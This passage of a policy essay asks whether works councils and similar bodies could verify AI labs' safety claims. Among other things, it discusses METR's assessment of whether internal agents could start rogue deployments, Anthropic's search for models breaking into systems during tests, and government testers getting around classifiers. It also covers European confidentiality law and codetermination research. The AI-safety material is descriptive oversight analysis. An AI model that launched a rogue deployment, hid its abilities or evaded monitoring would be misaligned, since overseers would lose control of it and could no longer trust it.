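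Labs have the same difficulty with their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its models broke into real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged. An outsider who wants to verify the result has to decide how far to trust a model's review of what other models did.

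### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR could read the raw chains of thought of the companies' internal models, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each company also gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally.

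METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could survive serious efforts to shut it down. It expected the situation to get worse within months. These findings were useful, and no works council could have reached them by reading published documents.

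METR acknowledged that any company could drop out silently until it approved the use of its non-public information, and that companies could redact or anonymise that information. METR disclosed such changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies could not veto the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

METR also needs good relations with the companies, and it acknowledged that this affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. None of this makes the findings wrong, and METR stands by them, but a lab can decline to invite an evaluator back, which gives the evaluator a reason to avoid offending it.

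The assessment covered all of each company's internal AI use during a fixed period, rather than a single model at its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of this kind are more promising than one-off checks before launch. That supports disclosure at fixed intervals, whoever receives it.

### Would a body of laypeople do worse?

On the questions METR asked, a council of claims handlers or data workers would have little chance of verifying the most important claims, since METR's specialists could not. Nobody learns from moderating images or processing claims whether a model is hiding its abilities. A hired expert would help the council understand the evidence, but would lack the same tests that METR's specialists lacked.

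Part of METR's difficulty, however, came from the terms of its access, which a law could change. A lab cannot quietly withdraw from a statutory duty. A body that exists by law and answers to its own voters is also freer to publish unflattering claims, and unions are used to awkward relationships with employers. Goodwill would still matter, as the experience of European Works Councils shows, but the body's existence would not depend on it.

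Affected people also know things that a specialist may miss. Suppose a lab reports that human experts review 80 per cent of the changes to its training pipeline. METR could count the approvals in the log, but the lab's engineers know whether "review" means an hour of careful reading or just a click on "approve". Data workers can tell whether the lab accurately describes the material they label. The Philadelphia police could establish that the tip was false without knowing anything about neural networks. In cases like these, the people affected may well be better verifiers than specialists, because the claim is about something they do or see themselves.

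This knowledge is patchy, because an engineer sees one team and a data worker sees the tasks that a contractor passes on. To check a figure for the whole lab, a body would have to collect observations from many people, preferably by asking a few standard questions so that it can compare the answers. UTOPIA shows the risk of leaving groups out, since its typographers knew page make-up thoroughly but could not speak for the journalists.

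Preparing a disclosure can also expose problems before the recipient reads anything. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first scan for break-ins had missed, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. A duty to give raw records to a works council might have the same effect, though perhaps less reliably, because a lab is likely to prepare more carefully for a recipient it expects to find mistakes.

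A lay body would need experts for the questions it cannot judge, and few such experts exist. If every works council, union and residents' group with information rights against a lab hired its own, they would compete for the same few dozen people, many of whom the labs would also like to hire. It would be cheaper for the bodies to share one permanent team, which they would appoint and the labs would fund through a levy. The team could examine the models and records, while the bodies' members supplied the questions and the knowledge of what happens at work.

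## Does confidentiality make the right useless?

An information right is still useful under a confidentiality duty if the duty covers only real secrets, ends when the reason for it ends, and lets representatives talk to each other and their advisers. Some European companies impose much wider duties, often on information that arrives too late to matter.

The case for secrecy is that companies may share information earlier. A company planning a merger may tell a few representatives months ahead if it trusts them to keep quiet, and otherwise tell them on the day of the press release. But representatives who have to keep quiet can't consult the people they represent. *EWC Confidential* (Meylemans and De Spiegelaere, 2020) describes a member of a European Works Council (EWC) whose managers told the council about future projects and let it influence decisions. In return, he could not inform his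 colleagues or get advice from his union. "What goes on in Europe stays in Europe," he said at a training session, and he was positive about the arrangement.

*How to deal with confidential information* (2021), a guide for European Works Council (EWC) members, warns that people often confuse requiring a council to keep information secret with withholding it from the council, and attributes the confusion to ambiguous legislation. A council that must keep information secret can at least question management about it.

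### Secrecy at four companies

Meylemans and De Spiegelaere studied the European Works Councils (EWCs) of four multinationals, three in chemicals and one in hotels and travel. They held ten interviews with council members and union coordinators, who advise an EWC on a union's behalf. They chose two companies because of past disputes about confidentiality and one for its good practice, so the cases show how secrecy works but not how common each pattern is. They considered secrecy legitimate if the information was sensitive and shared in good time, and illegitimate otherwise.

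The hotel and travel company's EWC had negotiated tight limits on confidentiality in its founding agreement. But at the first meeting, management handed over a package of documents with a cover page stating that some of the information was confidential and that members should therefore treat all of it as confidential. Members had to stay silent until the minutes came out about a month after each meeting.

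One chemical company printed "confidential" at the bottom of every slide. When members of its European Works Council (EWC) asked why, management answered that someone had copied and pasted it. The full EWC often received this information after the company had begun to carry out the decision. Another chemical company put an embargo on nearly everything it sent out in the two weeks before the annual meeting and lifted most of it the day after, but important news still came at the last moment.

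By contrast, the company with good practice gave its EWC members 150 pages before one reorganisation. They discussed them with management for two days and had three months to prepare their opinion. During that time they could talk to local employee representatives. Management asked for secrecy only on particular subjects, such as stock-market information, production figures and early plans to sell parts of the business.

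Meylemans and De Spiegelaere call this pattern a paradox. Policymakers expected companies to impose secrecy in exchange for sharing early, sensitive information, but three companies imposed it on information that was late and mostly harmless, while the company that shared the most imposed the least secrecy. In their summary, they go too far when they suggest that early, sensitive information came with no secrecy at all. The company with good practice did restrict some subjects, and the company with the copied slides provides a clearer exception.

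That company's EWC has a select committee of four members who deal with management between full meetings. Management consulted the committee early on sensitive plans but banned it from telling the other 20 or so members, sometimes including those from the country concerned. Two of the four worked near senior management in Belgium and occasionally learned things that they could not tell even the other two. One of them compared keeping these secrets to holding a ball under water, which is easy at first but too much for the muscles after a few days. The committee mostly complied because it expected that management would otherwise stop informing it. The committee gained some influence, but the rest of the EWC had little part in using it.

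Trust is the most likely explanation for the general pattern. Managers who want their European Works Council to stay unimportant can tell it little and stop it repeating what it hears, while those who value its opinion have less reason to do either.

When members challenged the confidentiality labels, management at all three of the more secretive companies agreed to narrow them, for instance to certain pages. At one, members walked out of a meeting because they had received no agenda or documents, and after about ten committee meetings the company agreed to send documents at least 15 days ahead. But narrower labels did not generally bring members earlier information about decisions. The hotel and travel company did begin consulting properly, but it had also changed its management.

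### What the survey adds

Meylemans and De Spiegelaere then tested these patterns on the 2018 survey of EWC members, which included three statements about confidentiality.

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management often refuses to give information on grounds of confidentiality | 39.4% | 23.6% | 33.4% |
| I often feel limited in talking to the employees I represent | 33.7% | 21.7% | 40.7% |
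| Representatives often challenge management over what is confidential | 45.9% | 27.1% | 21.7% |

The remaining members answered "don't know". No statement got majority support, so the three secretive companies are not typical. But a third of representatives often feel unable to talk freely to the people they represent, which is still a serious problem for bodies whose job is representation.

Among members who said management often withheld information, 51.1 per cent felt limited in what they could say, compared with 24.1 per cent of those who disagreed. If secrecy mainly encouraged management to share information, the first figure should be lower than the second.

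Of the members who described relations with management as hostile, 72.4 per cent said management often withheld information, compared with 24.3 per cent of those who strongly disagreed that relations were hostile. But only about 7 per cent of all members described relations as hostile, so hostile relations cannot account for most of the withholding.

These figures support the paradox only indirectly. The survey had no question about how sensitive the information was, and a frustrated member may agree with every complaint on the list. Some of the 24.1 per cent may also have been well informed but unable to talk about it, like the man at the training session.

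### How often do representatives leak?

Employers' main argument for secrecy is the risk of leaks. Meylemans and De Spiegelaere cite a 2016 survey covering 37 EWCs, which the consultancy ICF carried out for the European Commission. In it, 15 per cent of employers strongly agreed that informing and consulting the EWC led to breaches of confidentiality, but only 2 per cent of employee representatives did. They also cite a 2007 study by the consultancy GHK, which found that actual breaches were rare.

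The 2016 figures measure opinions, and each side had a reason to answer as it did. The sample was also small. If one manager answered for each EWC, 15 per cent would be five or six managers. This evidence doesn't show how often leaks happen, but it suggests that most employers with an EWC have not found them a serious problem.

Some sharing of confidential information probably never comes to light, so a count of known breaches can understate how far it spreads. A select committee member at the company with good practice said the committee discussed confidential matters with union officials it trusted to keep quiet. Management had not told the committee whom it could talk to, so this was hardly a betrayal, and nobody reported any harm.

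The number of recipients matters as well. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is then

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

This gives about 3 per cent for three people and 22 per cent for 25, the size of a typical EWC. An employer therefore has good reason to prefer a small committee. But if 2,000 people at an AI lab can already read a document, showing it to another 25 raises the number of possible leakers by little more than 1 per cent. A lab could fairly reply that its staff could lose their jobs for leaking, whereas outsiders may answer to voters who would approve of it.

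### The secret tests at Detroit Edison

The US Supreme Court weighed the risk of a leak in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979, reproduced by FindLaw). In 1971 the electricity company Detroit Edison invited staff to apply for six jobs maintaining instruments at its power plant in Monroe, Michigan. All ten applicants from the plant scored too low on an aptitude test, and the company gave the jobs to people from outside their bargaining unit. The union complained that the test was unfair and that the company had passed over senior employees. It asked for the questions, the answer sheets and each applicant's score.

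The company feared that the questions would reach future applicants and make the tests worthless, so it offered to show them to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union. The union refused because it did not think it should have to hire an outsider for ordinary union work. The National Labor Relations Board ordered the company to give the tests directly to the union, on condition that the union return them afterwards and not copy them or show them to likely applicants.

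The Supreme Court rejected that order by five votes to four. The majority held that the conditions were only as effective as the penalties for breaking them, and doubted that a court could punish the union for ignoring them, because the union had not been a party to the enforcement case. By six votes to three, the Court also let the company withhold scores linked to applicants' names unless the applicants consented.

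The four dissenters on the tests thought the union would keep the secret without any threat of punishment. It had represented the company's employees since about 1943 and would not want to damage that relationship. Leaked questions would also hurt members who had passed honestly. The dissenters added that a psychologist the union was required to use would become a partner in its case, and that the cost might stop a union from asking for information.

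The dissenters were probably right about the union's motives, but the company was also worried about accidental leaks, and it could not make the questions secret again after one. The union also managed fairly well without the questions. It had the studies validating the test, sample questions, details of the scoring, and the scores with names removed. The arbitrator found the pass mark too high and ordered the company to reconsider three applicants, one of whom got the promotion. The arbitrator did not think that lacking the tests had harmed the union's case.

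An appeals court later refused to enforce direct delivery of the tests, as OpenJurist's *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company* records. Another appeals court cited the ruling in 2024, according to the case-law site Go Syfert, for the rule that a union's bare claim to need information does not oblige the employer to supply it exactly as requested.

### Germany's section 79

German law is clearer about punishment. Under section 79 of the Works Constitution Act, works council members may not reveal or use business secrets that they learn through their office and that the employer has expressly declared confidential. The duty continues after they leave the council and also binds their experts. Breaching it is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, whereas an employer who informs the council late risks only a fine.

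The duty of confidentiality applies only if the information is a business secret and the employer has labelled it confidential. The law firm Heuking (2016) explains that planned job cuts do not become secret just because the employer marks them confidential, although details behind them, such as a plan to outsource part of the business, can be secret. If the insurer expected its AI assistant to replace 40 claims handlers, the works council could probably tell the claims handlers, but perhaps could not tell them what the supplier charges.

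In practice, council members may still defer to the confidentiality label more than they should. An employer who uses the label too freely faces little risk, but a member who ignores a doubtful label and turns out to be wrong could face prosecution, so a cautious member will obey it.

Section 79 also lets members discuss secrets with the rest of their council and with employee representatives on the company's supervisory board. That exception would have helped the Belgian select committee, which could not consult most of its EWC.

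Dutch law relies less on confidentiality labels. Works council members and their experts must keep all business secrets they learn confidential, and the employer can impose secrecy on other matters. mind's *Netherlands* describes a recommendation that employers impose this extra secrecy only in exceptional circumstances and without hindering the council's work.

### Separate tests for secrecy and withholding

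EU law has let management make information secret just by providing it expressly "in confidence". The hotel and travel company made full use of this rule on its cover page. *Directive (EU) 2025/2450*, which applies from 2029, sets conditions for doing so.

Management will be able to impose secrecy only to protect a legitimate interest of the company, judged by objective criteria in national law. It must give its reasons when it hands over the information and, where possible, set an end date. The duty of secrecy ends when those reasons no longer apply. A confidential cover page with no explanation or a copied and pasted label should fail this test.

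The test for withholding information is stricter. Management may keep information from an EWC only if sharing it would seriously harm the functioning of the company. The old rule also covered information that would merely be "prejudicial" to share, which could mean almost anything unwelcome. Management must explain its reasons in enough detail for a court to review the decision, but without revealing the secret. A country may also require management to get permission from a court or public authority before withholding information.

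Countries can go further and abolish the right to withhold information. The European Commission's *Final Minutes 3rd meeting of Expert Group E03694* (2026) record the chair explaining that governments may rely on a duty of confidentiality alone, as several already did under the old rules. The chair reasoned that sharing information with a European Works Council (EWC) in confidence serves the directive's purpose better than withholding it. In return, governments must be able to enforce the duty against representatives who leak.

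EWC members can go to court if a company labels information confidential or withholds it, and the case must move quickly enough for their rights to be useful. But the confidentiality label remains in force until the court rules. The directive allows but doesn't require countries to let courts halt the company's decision in the meantime, so a company could lose the argument over secrecy after the decision has taken effect. This would be a considerable advantage for an AI lab that releases models every few months.

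### Three kinds of sensitive information at a lab

An AI lab has better reasons for secrecy than a hotel chain, but they don't justify withholding everything it would prefer to keep quiet. Charnock and colleagues discuss labs' objections to disclosure on grounds of security, intellectual property and reputation. The information labs want to withhold on these grounds is security-critical, commercially sensitive or merely embarrassing, and each kind justifies a different disclosure rule.

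| Kind | Examples | Rule it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Security-critical | An unfixed weakness in the system that monitors internal models; how that system detects sabotage | Full detail only for a few experts; the findings for the whole body |
| Commercially sensitive | The date of the next release; the share of computing power used for internal research | Full disclosure to the body, with secrecy until a fixed date or event |
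| Merely embarrassing | A false tip to the police; a policy that nobody follows | No secrecy |

A leak of security-critical information could harm the public as well as the lab, and a council of claims handlers would gain little from the technical detail. The compromise that Detroit Edison offered suits this case well. The council would choose an expert to study the weakness and report back on how serious it is and whether the lab has fixed it.

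Confidential access of this kind can improve safety. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. For sharing documents, Charnock and colleagues suggest the encrypted transfers and similar secure channels that auditors already use.

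They also distinguish specific safeguards from alignment practices, the general methods a lab uses to shape how a model behaves. Describing such a method usually does not reveal a particular weakness, so security concerns do not justify a lab keeping all its safety work secret.

The union's 1979 objection would still apply, because the council would depend on its expert's judgement. The council should therefore be able to repeat the expert's main conclusion in public. For example, it could say that the monitoring missed a fifth of simulated attacks and that the lab had not yet fixed the problem, without explaining how the attacks worked.

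A leak of commercially sensitive information mainly hurts the lab, and the danger usually passes quickly. For example, rivals would like to know a release date six weeks ahead, but everyone knows it after the release. Temporary confidentiality is enough to protect such facts, while withholding them altogether would prevent the body from preparing a response. Labs that belong to listed companies, such as Google DeepMind, may also have to follow stock-market rules on information that could move the share price.

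Even temporary secrecy can make it hard to consult workers. Suppose a lab tells a body representing data workers that a new model will take over most image labelling in six weeks. The body can hardly ask labellers how this would affect them without revealing the plan. Heuking's distinction between job cuts and the business details behind them suggests a solution. The lab could keep the model's name, abilities and release date secret but let the body discuss the expected loss of work.

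**Merely embarrassing information.** Embarrassment is the weakest reason for secrecy and probably the most tempting. A bare information right gets much of its force from what other people think of the facts, so keeping embarrassing facts secret would remove that force. For example, secrecy would have spared Anthropic the Philadelphia police's public criticism.

Charnock and colleagues make a reasonable case that, even when a lab's internal governance is poor, outside reviewers can agree to keep their findings confidential, which may make the lab more willing to cooperate. This makes sense for a voluntary review, because the lab can refuse one. A lab with a statutory duty cannot refuse, so there is less need to offer it confidentiality in exchange for cooperation.

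It is less clear how the EU's test would treat embarrassment. A lab could argue that bad publicity drives away customers and staff, and that it has a legitimate interest in avoiding this. The directive leaves the objective criteria to national law, so a government that wants to exclude reputation as a reason for withholding information should do so expressly.

Many facts are sensitive for more than one reason. Suppose the share of changes to a lab's training pipeline that a human expert reviews falls from 80 to 30 per cent. The lab could argue that publishing the figure would help saboteurs, who would learn that fewer people are checking, and rivals, who would learn how far it has automated its research. The figure would also embarrass the lab. The lab could publish it and tell only the experts which parts of the pipeline go unreviewed. This would keep most of the useful information from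 saboteurs, though rivals would still learn something.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a lab redacted something for security or to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for removing examples from its August risk report, but removing them also made its monitoring look stronger. A lab has an interest in describing embarrassing facts as dangerous, and only someone who has seen the unredacted text can check whether it has done so.

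## Did information rights change how past technology was introduced?

Worker representatives have changed how some employers use new technology, but there is little evidence that they stop employers from adopting it. No study shows how much of their influence comes from information rights alone. Most researchers have looked at wages, investment and the number of digital tools, and have found small effects or none.

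### Why the effect of information is hard to isolate

Suppose the insurer introduces its AI assistant and agrees to delete the logs after 30 days. The works council had the right to hear about the plan, to discuss it and to block it. The insurer may have agreed because the council pointed out a problem, or because the council could have delayed the launch. A researcher who compares insurers with and without works councils can measure only the combined effect of all three rights.

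Companies with a council also differ from those without one. *What Does Codetermination Do?*, a review of the evidence by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), reports that workers use their right to representation in only about half of the companies where they have it. When researchers asked Finnish workers why they had not used the right, the most common answer was that the employer opposed it. Employers who never minded having a council may therefore be overrepresented among the companies that have one, and researchers who simply compare the two groups could mistake the effects of good management for effects of the council.

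The most reliable studies avoid this problem by using changes in the law that gave representation to some companies but not to similar ones.

### Workers on company boards

In Germany, workers elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors a company's top managers. Worker members have the same rights as the others, but they are almost always in the minority. A minority seat is therefore close to a very strong information right, because worker members take part in the board's discussions but cannot outvote united shareholders.

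Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of their board seats. A reform abolished this rule for corporations founded after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees, but kept it for older ones. Jäger, Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared corporations founded shortly before and shortly after that date. Older companies may differ from younger ones anyway, so the researchers also compared limited liability companies founded in the same periods, whose rules had not changed. If older and younger stock corporations differed more than older and younger limited companies did, the board seats were the likely reason.

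The seats raised wages by an estimated 1.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.9 to 3.9 per cent. For someone earning €4,000 a month, that is an estimated €40 more, with a range from €76 less to €156 more. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* by Jäger and Schoefer (2026) also finds that the seats did not change wage inequality within companies or the share of revenue that went to workers.

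The German companies with worker directors had, if anything, slightly more capital per worker than the others. Critics had expected investment to fall. In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with power over a company would start "eating it up", and that investors would then stay away.

In the early 1990s Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to board-level representation. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared these companies with slightly smaller ones. Wages rose by an estimated 1.6 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of workers who left without moving to another job fell by two percentage points, and job satisfaction rose moderately.

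Jäger and Schoefer also report fairly large gains in labour productivity in Finland. They suggest this is because Finnish companies and their workers negotiate the form of representation, and usually settle on sharing information and a softer kind of voice than in Germany. Designs "closer to pure voice" therefore seem to help companies and protect jobs without giving workers much more bargaining power over pay. This is the most encouraging finding for information rights in these studies, but it rests on a comparison of two countries that differ in many other ways, and the 2021 review had described the Finnish effects on company performance as statistically insignificant.

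A second Finnish reform is a closer test of information and consultation rights without a veto. In 2008 Finland extended workplace representation to companies with 20 to 30 employees. Jäger and colleagues explain that such representatives have little more than information and consultation rights in most countries, and their list of exceptions does not include Finland. The reform had no measurable effect on wages, on how many people left their jobs or on company performance, but it made workers moderately more satisfied.

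### Three explanations for the small effects

Jäger and colleagues also looked for effects on whole economies, which a comparison between companies could miss. They studied ten reforms in Europe between 1960 and 2019 and compared each country with a weighted mix of countries that had no such reform at the time. They found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity or labour's share of national income, although their estimates are imprecise.

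The simplest of three proposed explanations for why representation changes so little is that the laws give representatives little authority. Fewer than 5 per cent of Finnish worker directors believed they could affect strategic decisions, while 15 per cent thought they could affect wages and 30 per cent thought they could improve working conditions. Representatives in several countries said that managers made strategic decisions elsewhere and then presented them as settled. Members of European Works Councils say much the same.

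The second explanation is that many European managers already involve their workers informally. In a 2019 survey, about 65 per cent of managers in workplaces without formal representation said that workers had a moderate or great influence on decisions about working conditions. In workplaces with formal representation, 45 per cent said the same of the representatives. The comparison is rough, because managers who deal with a works council may have a stricter idea of what counts as influence.

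The third explanation is that unions, industry-wide pay agreements and labour laws may already do much of what representatives would otherwise do. But worker directors did not raise wages significantly even in German industries where fewer companies follow these agreements, so Jäger and colleagues doubt that the agreements explain the small effect on pay.

The first explanation matters most for an AI lab. When to release a model is a strategic decision, and even representatives with a seat and a vote on the board say they have almost no influence on strategy. They have more influence on working conditions. In one Swedish survey, 96 per cent of managing directors said workplace representatives had a large or very large influence on decisions in this area. An information right might therefore affect how a lab's engineers work with an internal model more than it affects whether the lab sells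 it.

### Do works councils slow down new technology?

The evidence is mixed on whether works councils delay or prevent new technology, as employers often fear. In *Do German works councils counter or foster the implementation of digital technologies?* (2019), Genz, Bellmann and Matthes used German data from 2016 and found fewer digital technologies in workplaces with a council. Where many employees did physically demanding work, however, councils seemed to encourage the technology. This may be because councils consider how a tool affects the job, and so are more willing to accept a machine that lifts heavy parts than software that monitors workers' output.

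The employer-funded German Economic Institute surveyed companies in 2022. *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, by its researcher Stettes, reports no significant difference in the number of digital technologies between companies with and without worker representation. It also finds that works councils can ease conflicts over digital change only under certain conditions. Across Europe, however, representation and technology use do seem to be associated. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2022) found that robots and other advanced digital tools were more common where workers had representatives.

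*Technologisation*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, summarises the institute's study of workers' careers after their plants introduced robots, comparing plants with and without a works council. Robots often led to job cuts, but works councils prevented them, and employees aged 55 and over benefited most. Productivity also rose more in the plants with councils. These effects are larger than those of board seats, perhaps because German works councils have stronger rights over dismissals than worker directors do. Because the councils have those rights, the study is not good evidence for the effect of information alone.

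### More monitoring where workers have representatives

The largest of these studies, *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023), examines software that monitors employees, using a 2019 survey of managers at more than 21,000 European workplaces. About a quarter of the workplaces had a union, works council or similar body, and 27 per cent used data analytics to monitor employees' performance. Monitoring was 3.6 percentage points more common in workplaces with a representative body, after controls for size, industry, country and several other differences.

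They explain this result with a model in which a works council can both discourage and encourage an employer to monitor workers. Negotiating with the council makes monitoring more expensive, and limits on the use of the data make it less useful for discipline. But workers may resent monitoring less if someone they elected has agreed to its limits. If resentment falls enough, an employer gains more from monitoring with a works council than without one.

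To better isolate the effect of representation, Belloc and colleagues used the fact that workers in many countries gain representation rights once their workplace reaches a certain size. They compared workplaces within four employees of the threshold on either side, which should otherwise be similar. Representation was 4.6 percentage points more common above the threshold, and monitoring was also more common.

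The two numbers are equal, which is a reason for caution. If the additional bodies caused all the additional monitoring, nearly every one of them must have led an employer to monitor when it otherwise would not have, which is hard to believe. The threshold may also increase monitoring by strengthening the rights of existing bodies, as it does in some countries, or the true effect may be smaller than the estimate. The monitoring result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a narrower range of sizes or looked only at companies with a single site.

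The study is still evidence against the idea that representatives generally prevent employers from using monitoring. But it measures only whether an employer uses monitoring, not how long the software keeps its logs or whether it affects anyone's pay, which are the details a works council negotiates. Councils could make a large difference to how employers use technology, and a survey about adoption would miss most of it.

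There is some indirect evidence of such a difference. Belloc and colleagues found that in workplaces where many people solve unfamiliar problems, monitoring was associated with fewer small improvements to products and processes, perhaps because people experiment less when they feel watched. Having a representative body seemed to offset this for processes but not for products. The researchers call this part of their work exploratory.

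### The OECD's experiment in three companies

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes an OECD experiment with workers at three German manufacturing companies. The workers used a simulated algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design they wanted.

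The negotiators agreed on a design that they judged to have kept the productivity gains and made the jobs better. In their summary of the experiment, Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that consultation preserved the gains and improved job quality, but they did not mention that this was the negotiators' own assessment.

Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other industries and countries. It covered only three companies, all of which had works councils with rights under German law. Managers who know that a council can block the real system have good reason to seek agreement on a simulated one. Agreement was also easier in an exercise than it would be with the participants' own jobs at stake. The experiment does show that productivity and job quality need not conflict, and that people who know the work can help find a design that serves both. The Scandinavian projects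 had reached a similar conclusion using cardboard and plywood mock-ups.

### Deutsche Telekom's AI agreement

Deutsche Telekom's group works council has obtained more information about AI than most works councils. Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Human-centered AI through employee participation*, using company agreements and interviews with council members. The council is unusually strong. It has 27 members and a special committee for IT. The company has more than 90,000 employees in Germany, nearly 80 per cent of its staff belong to a union, and in 2022 the German state still owned almost a third of its shares.

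In October 2022 the council and management signed an agreement called the AI Manifesto. Depending on how risky a system is and how far the planning has advanced, management must tell the council at an early stage about:

- the sources of the system's data, and how informative and sound the data are
- the model itself
- how the company will check the model's quality once it is in use
- what the company will do in an emergency

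The council and a joint expert group, which includes four people from management, also receive the methods and results of the system's training and tests. Management must present its digitalisation goals in advance, which gives the council time to deal with possible job cuts. This is useful because the company's systems automatically give people new tasks when AI takes over old ones, which makes it hard to see how much work has disappeared.

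Unlike the insurer, Deutsche Telekom develops AI tools itself, so it has the facts the council wants. Haipeter and colleagues warn that representatives may have much less influence where a company buys its AI from outside. In this respect an AI lab is closer to Deutsche Telekom than to the insurer, because the lab's staff work for the company that builds the model.

The council also obtained limits on what the company may do with AI. Employees must know when they are dealing with a learning machine. The company may not use AI to monitor their performance or behaviour, or to analyse their emotions. Only people may make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on staff, and an employee indirectly affected by a system's conclusions can ask for a review. If there are signs that someone is using a system in breach of the agreement, the council can demand an unscheduled check.

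To decide how closely to examine each system, the council sorts it into one of five levels:

| Level | Possible harm to employees | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | No separate rules |
| 2 | Some, such as less freedom to make decisions | Transparency duties and a risk assessment |
| 3 and 4 | Regular to significant, such as sensors that record behaviour | Approval in advance, or a ban |
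| 5 | Unacceptable, such as monitoring that affects pay | The council refuses consent unless the company can rule out the harmful use |

The council used to negotiate a separate agreement for every new digital tool, which took too long as the number of tools grew. Now general rules cover all IT systems. For each new system, management informs the council, the two sides draw up a profile, and they negotiate only if the profile shows a problem that the rules do not solve. This also benefits management, which can introduce harmless systems faster.

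Council members said they had rarely needed their veto, and that when they did use it, the cause was often a misunderstanding. The council and management therefore settled most everyday issues by sharing information and discussing them. But management knew throughout, including when signing the agreement, that the council could refuse. The case does not show what management would have disclosed or conceded to a council with only an information right.

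It also does not show how well the agreement protects employees. Haipeter and colleagues relied on the council's own account and did not measure stress, workload or jobs. Three of the four work at an office that Ruhr University Bochum runs jointly with the union IG Metall, so they probably had some sympathy for the council's approach. They acknowledge that the new rules were still in a learning phase a year after the signing.

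There is more evidence that works councils can get specific uses of technology banned. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* reports that many German works agreements prohibit collecting data on individual performance, which can limit the use of software that analyses employees' speech. At the insurer, such an agreement would probably rule out scoring each claims handler's calls, though it could perhaps still allow team averages.

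### Other companies' works councils

Few councils have as much influence as Deutsche Telekom's, though IBM's German works council comes close. It reached an agreement on AI in 2020, after workshops in which council members, personnel staff and the company's IT specialists learned the technical basics together. At Siemens, management had to fill in an "AI card" describing each AI application and its possible effects on jobs, but in 2023 the council was still acting only after the company had introduced a system. Siemens had a strong union and a large works council too, so resources alone do not explain the difference.

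Haipeter and colleagues conclude from earlier research that works councils in most companies react to digital technology instead of shaping it. They try to prevent dismissals and limit monitoring, but seldom propose a different design. In a survey by IG Metall, only a minority of councils heard about planned changes early and took part in them.

IG Metall tried to change this with a project that gave works councils outside consultants and up to ten workshops at each site. Nearly 100 companies took part, and about 20 reached an agreement with their council, mostly on how the council would be involved in future projects. That is a modest result for so much help, although councils can also learn things from workshops that don't show up in agreements.

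Researchers have only begun to study whether this kind of influence changes the way companies use AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils, calls the question "largely unstudied".

### Weak rights or greater trust?

Worker representation has small effects on wages and investment. The rights may do no harm because they are too weak to change much, or they may work by building trust, which measures of wages and investment do not capture.

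Companies sometimes keep their workforce just below the size at which costly rules apply, but they do not do this to avoid giving workers these rights. In one survey, 71 per cent of German executives opposed abolishing the rule that gives workers a minority of board seats. Both findings are compatible with two explanations. Executives may accept worker representation because it cannot outvote them, or because it helps them get on with their staff.

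If information rights had little effect because they were weak, stronger rights should have larger effects, and to some extent they do. German works councils, which have vetoes, are associated with slightly higher wages and fewer dismissals, while the Finnish workplace reform changed neither. Worker directors' lack of influence on strategy also fits this explanation.

There is also some evidence, though less, that information rights build trust. Both Finnish reforms made workers more satisfied, although the researchers detected no other effect of the second. *Does employee representation foster employees’ experience of workplace democracy?* (2026) found that employees in East German workplaces with a works council experience more democracy at work. heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* quotes Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, who acknowledges that consulting the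 works council may occasionally delay a new AI system but considers the time well spent. The monitoring study is also consistent with an effect on trust, if workers accept software more readily once their representatives have agreed to its limits.

Trust may be weaker at foreign-owned companies, however. Jäger and colleagues cite research showing that foreign employers in Germany have less cooperative relationships with their works councils than German employers do, and that councils are associated with higher productivity only at German-owned companies. An American lab with an office in Munich might therefore benefit less from its council than a German company would. But a study by Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke found that worker directors had similarly small effects in France, where relations between unions and employers are much more hostile. Worker directors therefore seem to do no harm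 even where relations are unfriendly.

The two explanations probably apply to different decisions. Representatives have little power over strategy, but they have some over working conditions, and trust makes that power easier for both sides to use. This would explain why Deutsche Telekom's council could ban employee monitoring but rarely needed its veto. The findings on investment and productivity are mildly reassuring about the cost to a lab, but most of these companies had far less to lose from a short delay than a lab in a close race with rivals.

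### Rare and severe harm

None of these studies measures whether worker representation prevents rare, severe harm, which is the main reason for wanting outside oversight of frontier AI. Such an effect would be hard to detect even in a very large study. Suppose that each year one company in 1,000 causes a severe accident with AI, and an information right would halve this rate. If researchers followed 1,000 companies without the right and 1,000 with it for five years, they could expect about five accidents in the first group and two or three in the second. A difference of that size often arises by chance, and researchers have only a handful of frontier labs to study.

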